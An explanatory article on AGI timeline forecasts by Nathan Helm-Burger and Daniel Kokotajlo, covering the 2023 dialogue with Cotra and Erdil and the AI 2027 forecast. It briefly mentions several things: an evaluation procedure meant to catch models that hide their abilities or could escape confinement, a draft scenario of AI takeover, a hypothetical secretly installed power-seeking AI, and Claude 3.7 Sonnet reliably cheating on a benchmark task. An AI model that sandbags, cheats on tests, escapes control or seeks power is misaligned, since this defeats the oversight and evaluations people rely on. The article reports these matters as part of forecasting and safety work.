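# "Timelines explanation post part 1 of ?" and Daniel Kokotajlo's reasons for short AGI timelines

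## The 2022 post, its author, and where Kokotajlo gave his own reasons

*Timelines explanation post part 1 of ?* is a short essay about how soon dangerous artificial intelligence will arrive. Nathan Helm-Burger, a machine-learning engineer with a master's degree in neuroscience, published it on 12 August 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, did not write it. He explained elsewhere why he expected advanced AI soon, and he used different reasoning to reach his dates.

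An "AI timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Ideally, it is a probability distribution that gives a chance to each year and to "much later" or "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. People argue most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, though forecasters test for it in different ways. Researchers on AI risk care about the date because it limits the time left for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

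### The estimate of August 2022

Helm-Burger had been writing a longer account of his views, kept getting lost in the details, and decided to publish it in pieces. He hoped critics would show him which parts most needed explaining. The post drew almost no discussion.

He estimated that it would take "about 10 +/- 4 years" for someone to develop a dangerously capable model, which means 2028 to 2036 when counted from 2022. He called this range his "main probability space", which suggests that most of his probability lay inside it, but he gave no percentage. Treating the midpoint, 2032, as his median would be a guess.

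He also left a small chance, outside that range, that abilities would jump suddenly because researchers found a much better algorithm or built scaffolding (software that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its output) that let a model improve itself. People he had talked to gave him reasons to think this was improbable but none to think it was impossible, and with so much at stake, the low probability did not reassure him. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't support a particular date.

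Helm-Burger left out most of the reasons that would support his estimate. He wrote that his training in neuroscience had given him specific hypotheses about abilities that the human brain has and the best language models of 2022 lacked. He declined to name them because he did not want to help people trying to make AI more powerful. He doubted that his silence would achieve much, since he knew of several groups, some funded mainly by the US military, that were already searching neuroscience for better algorithms. His caution is understandable, but readers can't check the estimate without knowing which abilities he had in mind, how hard he thought each would be to reproduce, and how he got from there to ten years.

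He was more forthcoming about what to do. He wanted evaluations, tests that would show whether a model had dangerous abilities before anyone released it, and he pointed to a project run by Beth Barnes, who later founded the testing organisation METR. He also sketched a procedure of his own:

- Impair the model on purpose, for instance by adding noise to its internal workings, and run the tests.
- Remove a little of the impairment and run them again, and so on upwards.
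- Stop if the model shows signs that it could escape its confinement, or if its scores flatten or dip suspiciously, since it may then be hiding what it can do.

The tests were meant mainly to detect unexpectedly large jumps in strategic planning and self-improvement. That fits the rest of the post, because a warning is more useful than a more precise date to someone who cannot rule out a sudden jump.

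### Helm-Burger's later view

Helm-Burger went on to work on AI evaluations at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In December 2024 he wrote on LessWrong that he had been arguing for "2027-ish AGI" for several years, and his forum profile gives "timelines of around 2024-2027". Neither appears to agree with the range of 2028 to 2036.

The later statements are about AGI and the post is about a "dangerously capable model", so they don't directly contradict each other. But he would consider an AI that could do nearly all human mental work dangerous, so he should expect the dangerous model no later than AGI, and the post has it arriving later. The most likely explanation is that he shortened his forecast not long after August 2022.

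He also became more open about his reasoning. In a comment written before OpenAI released GPT-5, he said he thought the best models lacked "mastery", the skill of working out how some part of the world behaves by acting on it. In his view, a model could write a decent paper from somebody else's data but could not run the pilot studies, adjust the settings and build its own rough picture of what was going on. He thought bigger versions of existing systems might acquire this skill at great expense, and that better algorithms would make it far cheaper.

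He thought that Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, two researchers who had estimated how much computation the brain performs, had overestimated the part that matters for AGI by a factor of 10 to 100. He also thought that current algorithms waste much of the computation they receive. If he is right on both counts, algorithms, rather than chips or data, are limiting progress. He predicted that a model about as capable as he expected GPT-5 or GPT-6 to be could automate the search for better algorithms. The search would take a year at most, so the breakthroughs would come within two or three years.

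In a later essay, *A path to human autonomy*, Helm-Burger addressed the objection that past progress gives little reason to expect a millionfold improvement in the next five years. By his rough figure, seven years of research had improved on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by a factor of a thousand. He answered that extrapolating from this only works if the amount of research effort stays about the same. Once AI does the research, each advance increases that effort, which can speed up further progress. He added that the rates at which animals learn suggest that present methods are far from the best possible.

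The reply shows that a millionfold gain is conceivable. He didn't claim much more than that, calling it a "worst likely case" that society should prepare to survive. The evidence from animals is relevant to how much room there is for improvement, but not to whether a model of the GPT-5 or GPT-6 class could find the improvement within a year, which the date depends on. When he wrote the essay, he estimated the speedup from coding assistants at 5 to 20%, and thought that a leap to more than 100% could set off the feedback loop.

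### Kokotajlo and "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo left a doctoral programme in philosophy to work at AI Impacts, a forecasting group, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk and then to OpenAI, according to his biography on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he now directs.

Kokotajlo made his name with *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a forecast dated 6 August 2021, a year before Helm-Burger's post and more than a year before ChatGPT. He described 2022 as plausibly as he could, then described 2023 as if that account were true, and continued year by year to 2026. He argued that most stories about the future start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. Working forwards forces the writer to ask at each step what would really happen next.

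In his story, companies turn text predictors into chatbots in 2022. The excitement becomes "insane" in 2023, when the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and fades somewhat in 2024. By 2025 developers care less about size and more about letting models run for longer before they answer. They do this with what he called bureaucracies, in which several runs of a model pass notes to one another and check each other's work. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for serious economic tasks.

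Much of this happened. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge, praised the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* but also listed misses: the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024 as predicted; an AI played the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2022, not 2025 as predicted; and the predicted flood of AI propaganda did not come. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the text with Kokotajlo, who conceded that he was wrong about the propaganda and said that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He had also expected agents to come from language models trained on games, but developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

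This is some reason to trust his later forecasts, but one good scenario is weak evidence, and people looked back at this one partly because it had turned out well. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He also said that *AI 2027* covers fewer calendar years but more technological change, which should make it harder to get right.

In December 2022 Kokotajlo added a note to his 2021 story *What 2026 looks like* explaining why it ended in 2026. His median timeline when he wrote it had been "something like 2029", and in his unfinished draft for 2027 AI takes over. He found that part difficult to write and published the story without it. When he announced *AI 2027* for the AI Futures Project, he said that he had "chickened out". People who expected advanced AI in twenty years or more had read the story and found it about right, and he thought they had not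 noticed that it implied a shorter timeline. He challenged them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up AI research, or to take over, and that the AIs in his 2026 did not already have, at least in a weak but fast-improving form.

It is a good challenge because a sceptic has to name the obstacle. But a lot depends on the word "weak". An AI that can sometimes do a piece of research may be one year or fifteen years away from doing it reliably, and we can't tell which from the story. Kokotajlo's later arguments with other forecasters are largely about how long that gap will last.

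OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, and by the end of that year his median estimate for AGI had fallen to 2027. He wrote that this was mostly because of public information rather than what he saw inside the company. He could say less in public while he worked there, and no sequel to the post appeared. He resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez said he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement so that he could speak openly.

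Kokotajlo gave his reasons for expecting AGI around 2027 in a dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil that LessWrong published in November 2023. His colleague Eli Lifland posted the "benchmarks and gaps" argument in December 2024, and it became one of the forecasting methods behind *AI 2027*.

### Why the endpoint changes the date

Kokotajlo's median has moved by decades, and part of the movement comes from changes in the question. Lifland collected the record in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Up to early 2024 it runs:

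| When | What Kokotajlo was forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machines match human intelligence (30% by 2040) | about 2070, inferred |
| Early 2020 | Human-level machine intelligence (40% by 2040) | about 2050, inferred |
| November 2020 | The "point of no return" | 2030 |
| August 2021 | "AI timelines", no test stated | 2029 |
| December 2022 | "Overall timelines", no test stated | 2027 |
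| November 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| February 2024 | AGI | 2027 |

The first two medians are reconstructions. A 30% chance by 2040 doesn't determine when the chance reaches 50%, which depends on what one assumes about the years after 2040. If the chance were the same every year from 2018 on, the median would be near 2061, while Lifland's looser reading gives 2070. The drop from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 also involves a change of endpoint, since the point of no return, after which people can no longer alter the outcome, could come before AI matches them at everything.

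The choice matters just as much for the endpoints in use today. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding is one part of AI research, and AI research is one part of cognitive work, so the first milestone should come earlier. The gap between them depends on how much automated research speeds up later progress. Forecasters who expect a large speedup will put the two dates close together, as Lifland did in April 2025 with 2030 for a similar coding milestone and 2031 for AGI, but someone who expects a small speedup could accept the 2030 date and still put AGI decades later.

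In 2023, Kokotajlo said that remote jobs would be "automatable", which is a claim about what AI can do. Employers might take years to automate them, so employment figures alone could not prove him wrong.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, but the scenario kept to 2027 because that was his mode, the single year he thought most likely. The median can be later than the mode because AGI could arrive many years after the most likely year but only a few years before it. Several newspapers later compared his old mode with a newer median, which made his change of mind look bigger than it was.

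In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead admitted that they had not been clear about whether their forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. From that August on, their dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects regulation to slow it would need to add time.

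## November 2023: Kokotajlo's argument against Cotra and Erdil

In November 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil spent three hours debating in writing why they expected advanced AI at such different times. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, moderated the exchange and published it there as *AI Timelines* (Habryka, 2023). Cotra, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had written a draft report that forecast when advanced AI would arrive based on how much computation it would need. Erdil worked at Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI.

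All three forecast when AI will be able to do 99% of the jobs that people currently do fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. Since they used the same test, different definitions of AGI can't explain much of the gap. They also forecast when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy, for which Erdil's median was 2177, but they spent most of their time discussing the jobs question.

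### How much compute AGI needs

Kokotajlo started from a version of Cotra's model that the researcher Tom Davidson had extended to account for AI speeding up AI research. A forecaster using the model estimates how much computation, or "compute", it would take to train AGI, and then when developers will have that much. The model treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. In 2020, Kokotajlo had compared about half a dozen forecasting methods, including polls of AI scientists, extrapolations of world economic output and inferences from stock prices. The more he thought about them, the worse the alternatives to Cotra's approach seemed to him.

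Erdil was less sure that the method works. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra about the date. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect the long wait that is normal for a technology nobody has a concrete plan to build.

Erdil could not say what the model was missing, and he thought any particular suggestion would probably be wrong. But he had missed something before. Cotra's report included an upper bound based on the computation evolution performed in producing the human brain, and Erdil had thought it solid. He later noticed that it needed a correction, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to make the estimate. The correction turned out to be too small to matter, but he hadn't known that when he trusted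 the bound.

Cotra thought 50% was too low, because many different routes to AGI rely on more compute. She added that the people who came closest to predicting when AI would get interesting, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, had reasoned from compute. Erdil was unimpressed because, as he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If it happens in 2037 instead, it will have taken 49 years rather than 22.

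This part of the argument made no progress because nobody had named the obstacle, so nobody could refute it. Erdil's position is still reasonable, and it is closer to Cotra's than you would think from their medians. Half of his probability follows her forecast, and she puts half of hers before 2036, so he should have given AI at least a 25% chance of passing the test by then.

### Training mostly on short tasks

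The amount of compute needed depends on what developers have to train the AI to do. Someone balancing a broom finds out in less than a second whether a movement worked, while someone running a company may wait months or years. According to the "horizon length hypothesis", an AI needs much more compute to learn tasks with slow feedback. Cotra's original report put most of its probability on training with medium or long waits for feedback. Kokotajlo thought developers could train almost entirely on short tasks, such as predicting what comes next in a text, and add a small amount of training on long ones. He expected this to work after perhaps a few years of tinkering.

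He gave the case of 100 trillion short examples and at most 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about twelve days. If each short example covers one second, the short examples contain 10<sup>14</sup> seconds of experience. The long tasks contain at most the same amount (10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup>), so adding them at most doubles the total. If all 100 trillion examples had to be twelve-day tasks, the total would be a million times larger than with the short examples alone. He had also become less interested in comparisons with the size of the human brain. For both reasons, he thought AGI would need a few orders of magnitude less compute than Cotra did.

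Cotra had mostly come to agree with this by 2023. She counted Kokotajlo among the few people who had been more right than she was in 2020 about how developers would build advanced AI and how quickly they would progress. But she still thought developers would need larger models and more tinkering than he expected, mainly because language models were bad at learning new things from a few examples.

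People had been impressed that GPT-3 could translate from English to French after seeing a couple of translations. Cotra pointed out that GPT-3 already knew both languages and had learned only that translation was the task. GPT-4 was better and could pick up a new party game, but she still saw nothing like what she called savannah-to-boardroom generalisation, in which human brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah turn out to be able to run companies. She was also worried about how models handle strange or deliberately misleading inputs. Vision systems had seemed good enough for self-driving cars years earlier, except in rare situations, and handling those took bigger systems and a lot of extra work.

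Kokotajlo replied that a large group of AI agents could make progress despite errors if the agents noticed and recovered from them. Cotra agreed, and said the question was whether that would take four years or longer. They acknowledged that they agreed on the kinds of difficulty but not the amounts.

### From GPT-4 to a remote engineer

Kokotajlo trusted a more concrete argument over the general ones. GPT-4 was already fairly good at coding, and he did not believe it would take another ten years and a ten-thousandfold increase in training compute to build a system that could do the work of a remote OpenAI engineer while thinking ten times as fast. He thought such a system would speed up research a lot, even with humans still choosing what to research.

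Cotra thought the ten-thousandfold figure was about right. It is less than two steps in the GPT series, so it would lead to something short of GPT-6. She had repeatedly expected impressive lab results to become valuable products sooner than they did, and the products of 2023 were roughly what she had once imagined for 2021.

Kokotajlo explained the slow products differently. He thought the models had the ability, but companies had yet to do the "schlep", the tedious work of making something reliable and finding customers for it. If AI progress stopped that day, he said, people would still be getting orders of magnitude more economic value from AI in 2030. Erdil doubted that the increase would reach a hundredfold. He added that growing from $1 billion a year to $100 billion is easier than growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and that doubling the speed of AI research seemed to him more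 like the harder step. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his figure and that a hundredfold might be the upper limit, but he thought it was still easy to double the speed of research because there were so many improvements no one had made yet.

He also conceded that he had been wrong to assume that if he could see the fastest way to AGI, at least one AI company would pursue it wholeheartedly. He thought the companies' failure to do so had delayed AGI by a few years but had not changed the amount of compute needed. Both he and Cotra expected AI companies to use automated engineers well before the rest of the economy did, which limits how much one can infer from slow consumer products.

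A reader pressed him harder in the comments under *AI Timelines*, using as a test a software project that would take a skilled engineer a week. The reader argued that language models lacked long-term memory and could not work by exploring, drafting and revising, and that the existing workarounds were too rigid to fix this. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would require progress on both. He expected significant progress within one to three years, and said he would admit he was completely wrong if it had not come within four. This commitment is more useful than most of what he said in the dialogue because people could check it by late 2027.

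### Tenfold faster algorithms

Habryka asked why having more automated engineers would bring AGI much closer, since they can't build chip factories. He had the impression that recent progress had come mostly from putting more compute into existing designs. Erdil answered that better algorithms had probably been doubling the effect of a given amount of compute every year, though developers had been increasing compute even faster.

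Kokotajlo thought that algorithms had contributed about half of the progress. He was on one of OpenAI's capabilities teams, though he worked on safety research, and he guessed that the remote engineer he had described would let the team make algorithmic progress about ten times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress and that half speeds up tenfold, overall progress becomes about five and a half times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 10). At Erdil's rate of one doubling a year, algorithms take a little over three years to become ten times as efficient, compared with four months at ten times that rate.

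Cotra doubted that the first system that seemed to be doing an engineer's work would give the full tenfold speedup. Each half-step in the GPT series had taken hard work on many problems, from handling long texts to using thousands of chips efficiently. She expected the tenfold speedup to come later, after companies had reorganised their work around the new systems and used them to improve the systems that followed.

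This is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's argument, at least for an outsider. The tenfold figure was his own impression of his workplace, and he was reluctant to describe the improvements he had in mind. This part also depends on his low estimate of the compute AGI needs. He said that if he still believed AGI required a model with 100 trillion parameters, he would expect automated engineers to use up the easy improvements and then stall until bigger computers were available.

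So a lot depended on what would happen before compute became expensive to increase. In 2023 AI companies were spending far less on training than they could afford, and they could scale up quickly by buying more of the chips that already existed. Forecasters call this slack a compute overhang. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would slow down because it would require new data centres, new chip factories and more of the machines that go into them.

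Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that developers would reach AGI before the slack ran out. Cotra put the chance that AI could do the remote jobs by then at about 25%, and said it was hard to argue about 25% against 50% because the difference is one bit of evidence. It is slightly more, since going from 25% to 50% triples the odds and one bit only doubles them. But she was right that small differences in judgement greatly affected the dates, because anyone who thinks AGI will arrive just after the slack runs out has to add years of slower growth to their forecast.

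### How much to add for delays

Cotra told Kokotajlo that his timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you account for Hofstadter's law. Erdil said he would make the same complaint about Cotra's timetable. Kokotajlo suggested that they wanted to multiply the time remaining, while he would add something like three years. Erdil agreed, and said he would lengthen any forecast by a multiple unless he had a strong reason specific to the subject to add a fixed amount.

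Kokotajlo's reason was that Hofstadter's law is really the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a series of steps will take. It applies when forecasters imagine the steps one after another, but not when they extrapolate a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, to allow for delays.

Kokotajlo thought his shortest scenarios were plans and his longer ones were more like trends, so he corrected only the short ones. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, two years away, and he explained his median of 2027 by saying that he doubled the two years to four because things take longer than he expects. He was open to moving the median back a few more years, but found it very implausible that he should add fifteen.

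Kokotajlo is right about trends, but a trend in compute gives a date for AGI only if someone specifies how much compute is enough. To do that, he had to imagine that the tinkering with long tasks works, the engineer arrives, and research speeds up tenfold. The planning fallacy can affect each of these steps. Cotra made a similar point when she said that he might be seeing how something could be done and concluding that it was only a few years away, which she considers a poor guide to what happens.

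The planning fallacy can't account for Erdil's date, though. If Kokotajlo had tripled his two years instead of doubling them, he would have arrived at 2029. He would have to multiply them by twenty to reach Erdil's forty. Erdil's date comes mostly from his doubt about the whole compute-based approach.

Cotra also argued that when asking whether something will take four years or longer, doubt on any point favours longer, because there is so little room for it to take less time. Erdil wondered why the same wasn't true of twenty years. Cotra answered that society has done many more big, difficult things in twenty years than in four. In a later comment under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo said that uncertainty should normally widen a forecast on both sides. If the best guess is X years, both 2X and X/2 become more likely. He made an exception for the planning fallacy, where there is good reason to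 think that people predict dates that are too early. Widening a forecast evenly doesn't change its median, so Cotra's doubts only count against 2027 if they are one-sided. Her doubts about weak learning and awkward inputs probably are one-sided, since both are reasons for delay.

### Erdil's median world

Kokotajlo asked the others to describe a future in which AGI takes much longer. In Erdil's scenario, developers increase their largest training runs to between 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations within five to ten years, after which limited supplies make further increases harder. Algorithms keep improving, but more slowly. AI systems perhaps win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in about 2028, and individual AI companies earn around $30 billion a year by about 2033. (Progress on both was soon faster than in his scenario.)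 The AI industry looks like the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not transforming the economy.

Erdil expected the systems of that time to be very good at some things and strangely bad at others. He mentioned reports that GPT-4 could not play noughts and crosses properly, though it had probably seen the full solution in its training data. When doing engineering work, the systems might lose track of long reasoning, fail to debug complicated code, or have poor intuitions about which research was promising. Kokotajlo asked what would happen in 2030 if a company deliberately built a power-seeking AI and secretly put it in charge. Erdil said nothing notable would happen, because the AI wouldn't be capable enough to run the company.

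Kokotajlo then asked why the remaining work should take thirty years after 2030, rather than three or three hundred. Erdil said that his median was essentially the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. He gave a one-third chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance that it would take more than 175. This answer is honest but gives a critic little to test. He was most informative about what would change his mind. Cotra described an AI that had trained on several kinds of video game and then became decent at a completely new kind, such as a first-person shooter, after about an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards her view.

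Cotra leaned slightly against AI learning that flexibly within the next decade, but she didn't think it had to, because developers could train a system directly on AI research. The system would have an instinct for coding, like a grizzly bear's instinct for catching salmon. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the most likely first step, but he expected such a system to speed up research quickly, while she expected its narrowness to cause many small delays.

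### Six stages to superintelligence

Near the end Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario that finishes in 2026, and asked how likely everyone would think "AGI by 2027" after each stage. Habryka recorded these answers:

| Stage | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 (Q1 2024) | A company releases a better model than GPT-4, which can read a screen and use a keyboard and mouse | 50% | 28% | 6% |
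| 2 (Q3 2024) | Developers train it as a general assistant that can work on a task in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 (Q1 2025) | A bigger model, with better scaffolding, plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 (Q3 2025) | Millions of people treat a newer model as a co-worker, it keeps learning from their tasks, and AI researchers reportedly get about twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
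| 5 (Q1 2026) | The next version does basically all the AI research at its developer, while humans watch and make suggestions | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 (Q3 2026) | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, make it easier to see how much each person learns from a stage. Between stages 4 and 5, Erdil goes from 30% to 95%, so his odds rise from 0.43 (30/70) to 19 (95/5), a factor of about 44. Kokotajlo goes from 90% to 95%, so his odds rise from 9 to 19, a factor of about 2. Cotra's odds also rise by a factor of about 2.

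The earlier stages affect the three forecasts much more similarly. From the start to stage 4, the odds rise by a factor of 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and about 7 for Erdil. Erdil is still at 30% at stage 4 because he started at 6%. Seeing AI become a popular and useful co-worker would therefore not have settled his disagreement with Kokotajlo, and the ratio between their odds would have grown slightly.

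They disagree at that point about whether a useful co-worker soon becomes an automated researcher. Erdil's numbers imply that he doubted it. If stage 5 makes AGI 95% likely and he put it at only 30% after stage 4, he can't have given more than about a 32% chance (30/95) of getting from stage 4 to stage 5. Kokotajlo was nearly certain of AGI by stage 4, so he must have thought that the co-worker would soon become an automated researcher, or that AGI would come soon in some other way.

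Cotra was surprised that someone with Erdil's views would go as high as 95%, but they had read stage 5 differently. Erdil thought it meant that the AI could do almost all the work of running an AI company, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. Cotra thought the AI was doing the research while people managed it. Erdil said that on her reading he would be far below 95% and might not move from his 30% at all. The factor of 44 would then shrink to near 1. So he also disagreed with Kokotajlo about what automated research would prove. Kokotajlo saw it as the way to AGI, even if the first systems to do it were narrow, while Erdil thought a system could conceivably do the research and still lack the general ability to do other jobs.

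Erdil warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to decide later whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed but still thought the exercise worthwhile, since they could compare the next three years with it. Some readers mistook the scenario for his forecast. He later explained in the comments that it was "genuinely just a thought experiment" to find out what evidence would change people's minds, and that his median for AGI had been 2027, about a year later than in the scenario.

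## December 2024 to mid-2025: the benchmarks-and-gaps argument and AI 2027

In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo relied heavily on his own judgement that models as good at coding as GPT-4 would soon lead to an automated engineer. A year later, his colleague Eli Lifland divided that step into parts that forecasters could estimate separately.

Lifland was answering a question Kaj Sotala had asked on LessWrong on 23 December 2024. Sotala kept seeing people there say that AGI was five years away or less, mostly because of intuition or what employees of AI companies believed. He pointed to a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median date for AGI was 23 or 92 years away, depending on the wording of the question. He wanted someone to argue the case by examining the limitations of current models and explaining how developers would overcome them.

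Lifland called his answer the "benchmarks + gaps argument". Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion below it that he basically agreed.

### From a benchmark to AGI

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and AI "saturates" it when its scores reach the ceiling or some expert level. Lifland reasoned as follows:

1. The endpoint is AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast as they would without any AI from after 2024. An AI company could reach it by automating nearly all research engineering, which means writing and running experiments. The AI would also need average "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.
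2. The most relevant benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. There is roughly a 50% chance that AI saturates it by the end of 2025.
3. An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do the real job. It must also handle much longer tasks, tasks with poor feedback and large codebases, and it must become much cheaper or faster than people. There may be other gaps that nobody has thought of.
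4. AI could quite plausibly close these gaps within a few years, by the end of 2028.
5. The resulting AI may already count as AGI. If not, it speeds up research so much that AGI could follow within about a year.

Lifland was least sure how long the gaps would take to close. He admitted that the data were far from ruling out a long time. He also didn't defend the fivefold figure in his answer, which summarised a longer, unfinished draft. He liked the argument partly because it would get stronger as researchers built harder benchmarks and saw how quickly AI was closing the gaps.

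### What RE-Bench measures

METR released RE-Bench in 2024. Its seven tasks resemble engineering work at AI companies, such as writing scripts to train models or making code run faster. Each task has a scoring function that gives partial credit, and a reference solution scores 1. Human experts did the same tasks, so their scores can be compared with AI scores after the same number of hours.

According to *Technical Performance*, a report from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), the best AI systems scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours. With much more time, the humans scored twice as high as the AI systems. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a research supplement to *AI 2027*, reported that the median human score rose from 0.12 after two hours to 0.66 after eight.

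The AI agents also checked their scores more often, about 25 to 37 times an hour compared with 3.4 for the humans, and got much of their performance by adjusting the starting settings until their scores improved. This is a sensible approach to RE-Bench, but it only works when each attempt can be scored immediately, which is why Lifland listed poor feedback as a separate gap.

### Kokotajlo's two steps

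Kokotajlo gave his own version in January 2025, in the comments under the 2023 dialogue. Cotra had shortened her timeline considerably by then. She had been funding benchmarks made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to saturate them in 2026, but it now looked as if this would happen in early 2025. However, AI agents were still not useful to her, and one anecdotal estimate in the thread was that AI made its users only 5 to 30% more productive.

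Kokotajlo replied that he had never expected the AI of that time to be reliable. He thought that by the end of 2025 there would probably be an AI that "crushes RE-Bench" and could research and write machine-learning papers on its own. The papers would be mostly unimportant and often full of bugs, and AI companies would laugh at the idea of giving it a lot of computing power and letting it work unsupervised. Two years later, "maybe", AI would be able to do the research reliably.

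He therefore allowed about two years for the gaps, a year less than in Lifland's version. He didn't say how he arrived at two years. The first step is much easier to check than the second. A high RE-Bench score alone wouldn't be enough to confirm it, though, because he also predicted the papers.

Cotra objected that if good personal assistants in 2024 would have been evidence for short timelines, their absence had to be at least some evidence for longer ones. Kokotajlo thought this was reasonable, but it didn't change his view much. He expected useful assistants to become widespread only a year or two before superintelligence, because a company that had run a popular one for two years should be able to work out how to build one that greatly speeds up the company's research.

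### The forecast behind AI 2027

Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and forecasters from the company FutureSearch published their forecast with *AI 2027* in April 2025. They replaced the fivefold speed-up with a more demanding endpoint, the "superhuman coder". An AI company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The coder doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth doing.

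They used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. They left out one because it was too easy to do well on by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reliably cheated on it. They counted RE-Bench as saturated at an average score of 1.5, which would beat about 95% of the human attempts. The best score at the time was roughly 0.6, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached when it could make several attempts and keep the best one.

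They then estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, it would take to close each gap. They defined each milestone so that it included all the earlier ones, which allowed them to add the months together. These were their medians:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length: software projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
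| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Poor feedback: no tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specific projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters had the best data for task length. METR had measured AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Lifland thought that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of between half an hour and 15 hours, and that it would need a horizon of between 8 and 1,000 hours. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 2.7 and 89 hours, which are about five doublings apart. He expected each doubling to take about three months, for a total of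 15 months, fairly close to the 18 that his full simulation produced.

The forecasters also agreed most about task length. Their medians for everything else add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch. So they disagreed mostly about gaps that nobody had measured well, which was the weakness Lifland had pointed out in December.

### Turning months into a date

If AI saturates RE-Bench at the end of 2025, adding each forecaster's sum to that date gives a superhuman coder in autumn 2028 for Jurkovic, mid-2029 for Lifland and early 2032 for FutureSearch. But these dates assume that AI research continues at its 2024 pace, and Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived.

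Like Kokotajlo in 2023, they assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and overall progress 4.75 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 8.5). The algorithmic speed-up grows gradually as AI closes the gaps. If it starts at 1.1, it should be 1 + 0.1 × 75<sup>*x*</sup> at a fraction *x* of the way, which is about 1.87 at the halfway point. This shortens Lifland's 42.5 months to about 28 and moves the date from mid-2029 to spring 2028.

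Their code didn't do this. A bug made the speed-up 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. With the bug, the wait in the same example falls to about 22 months and the superhuman coder arrives in November 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic added a note in December 2025 saying that the bug had made the full model's median about nine months too early.

Adding up medians is only a rough guide because the estimates are lopsided. Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap ran from 0.8 to 45 months. His median was 6 months, but the average for the type of distribution he used is about 20, because the small chance of a very long delay pulls it up. With several such gaps, there is a good chance that at least one will take very long to close, so the median of the total is longer than the sum of the medians. The forecasters reduced this effect by assuming that if one gap is hard to close, the others probably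 are too.

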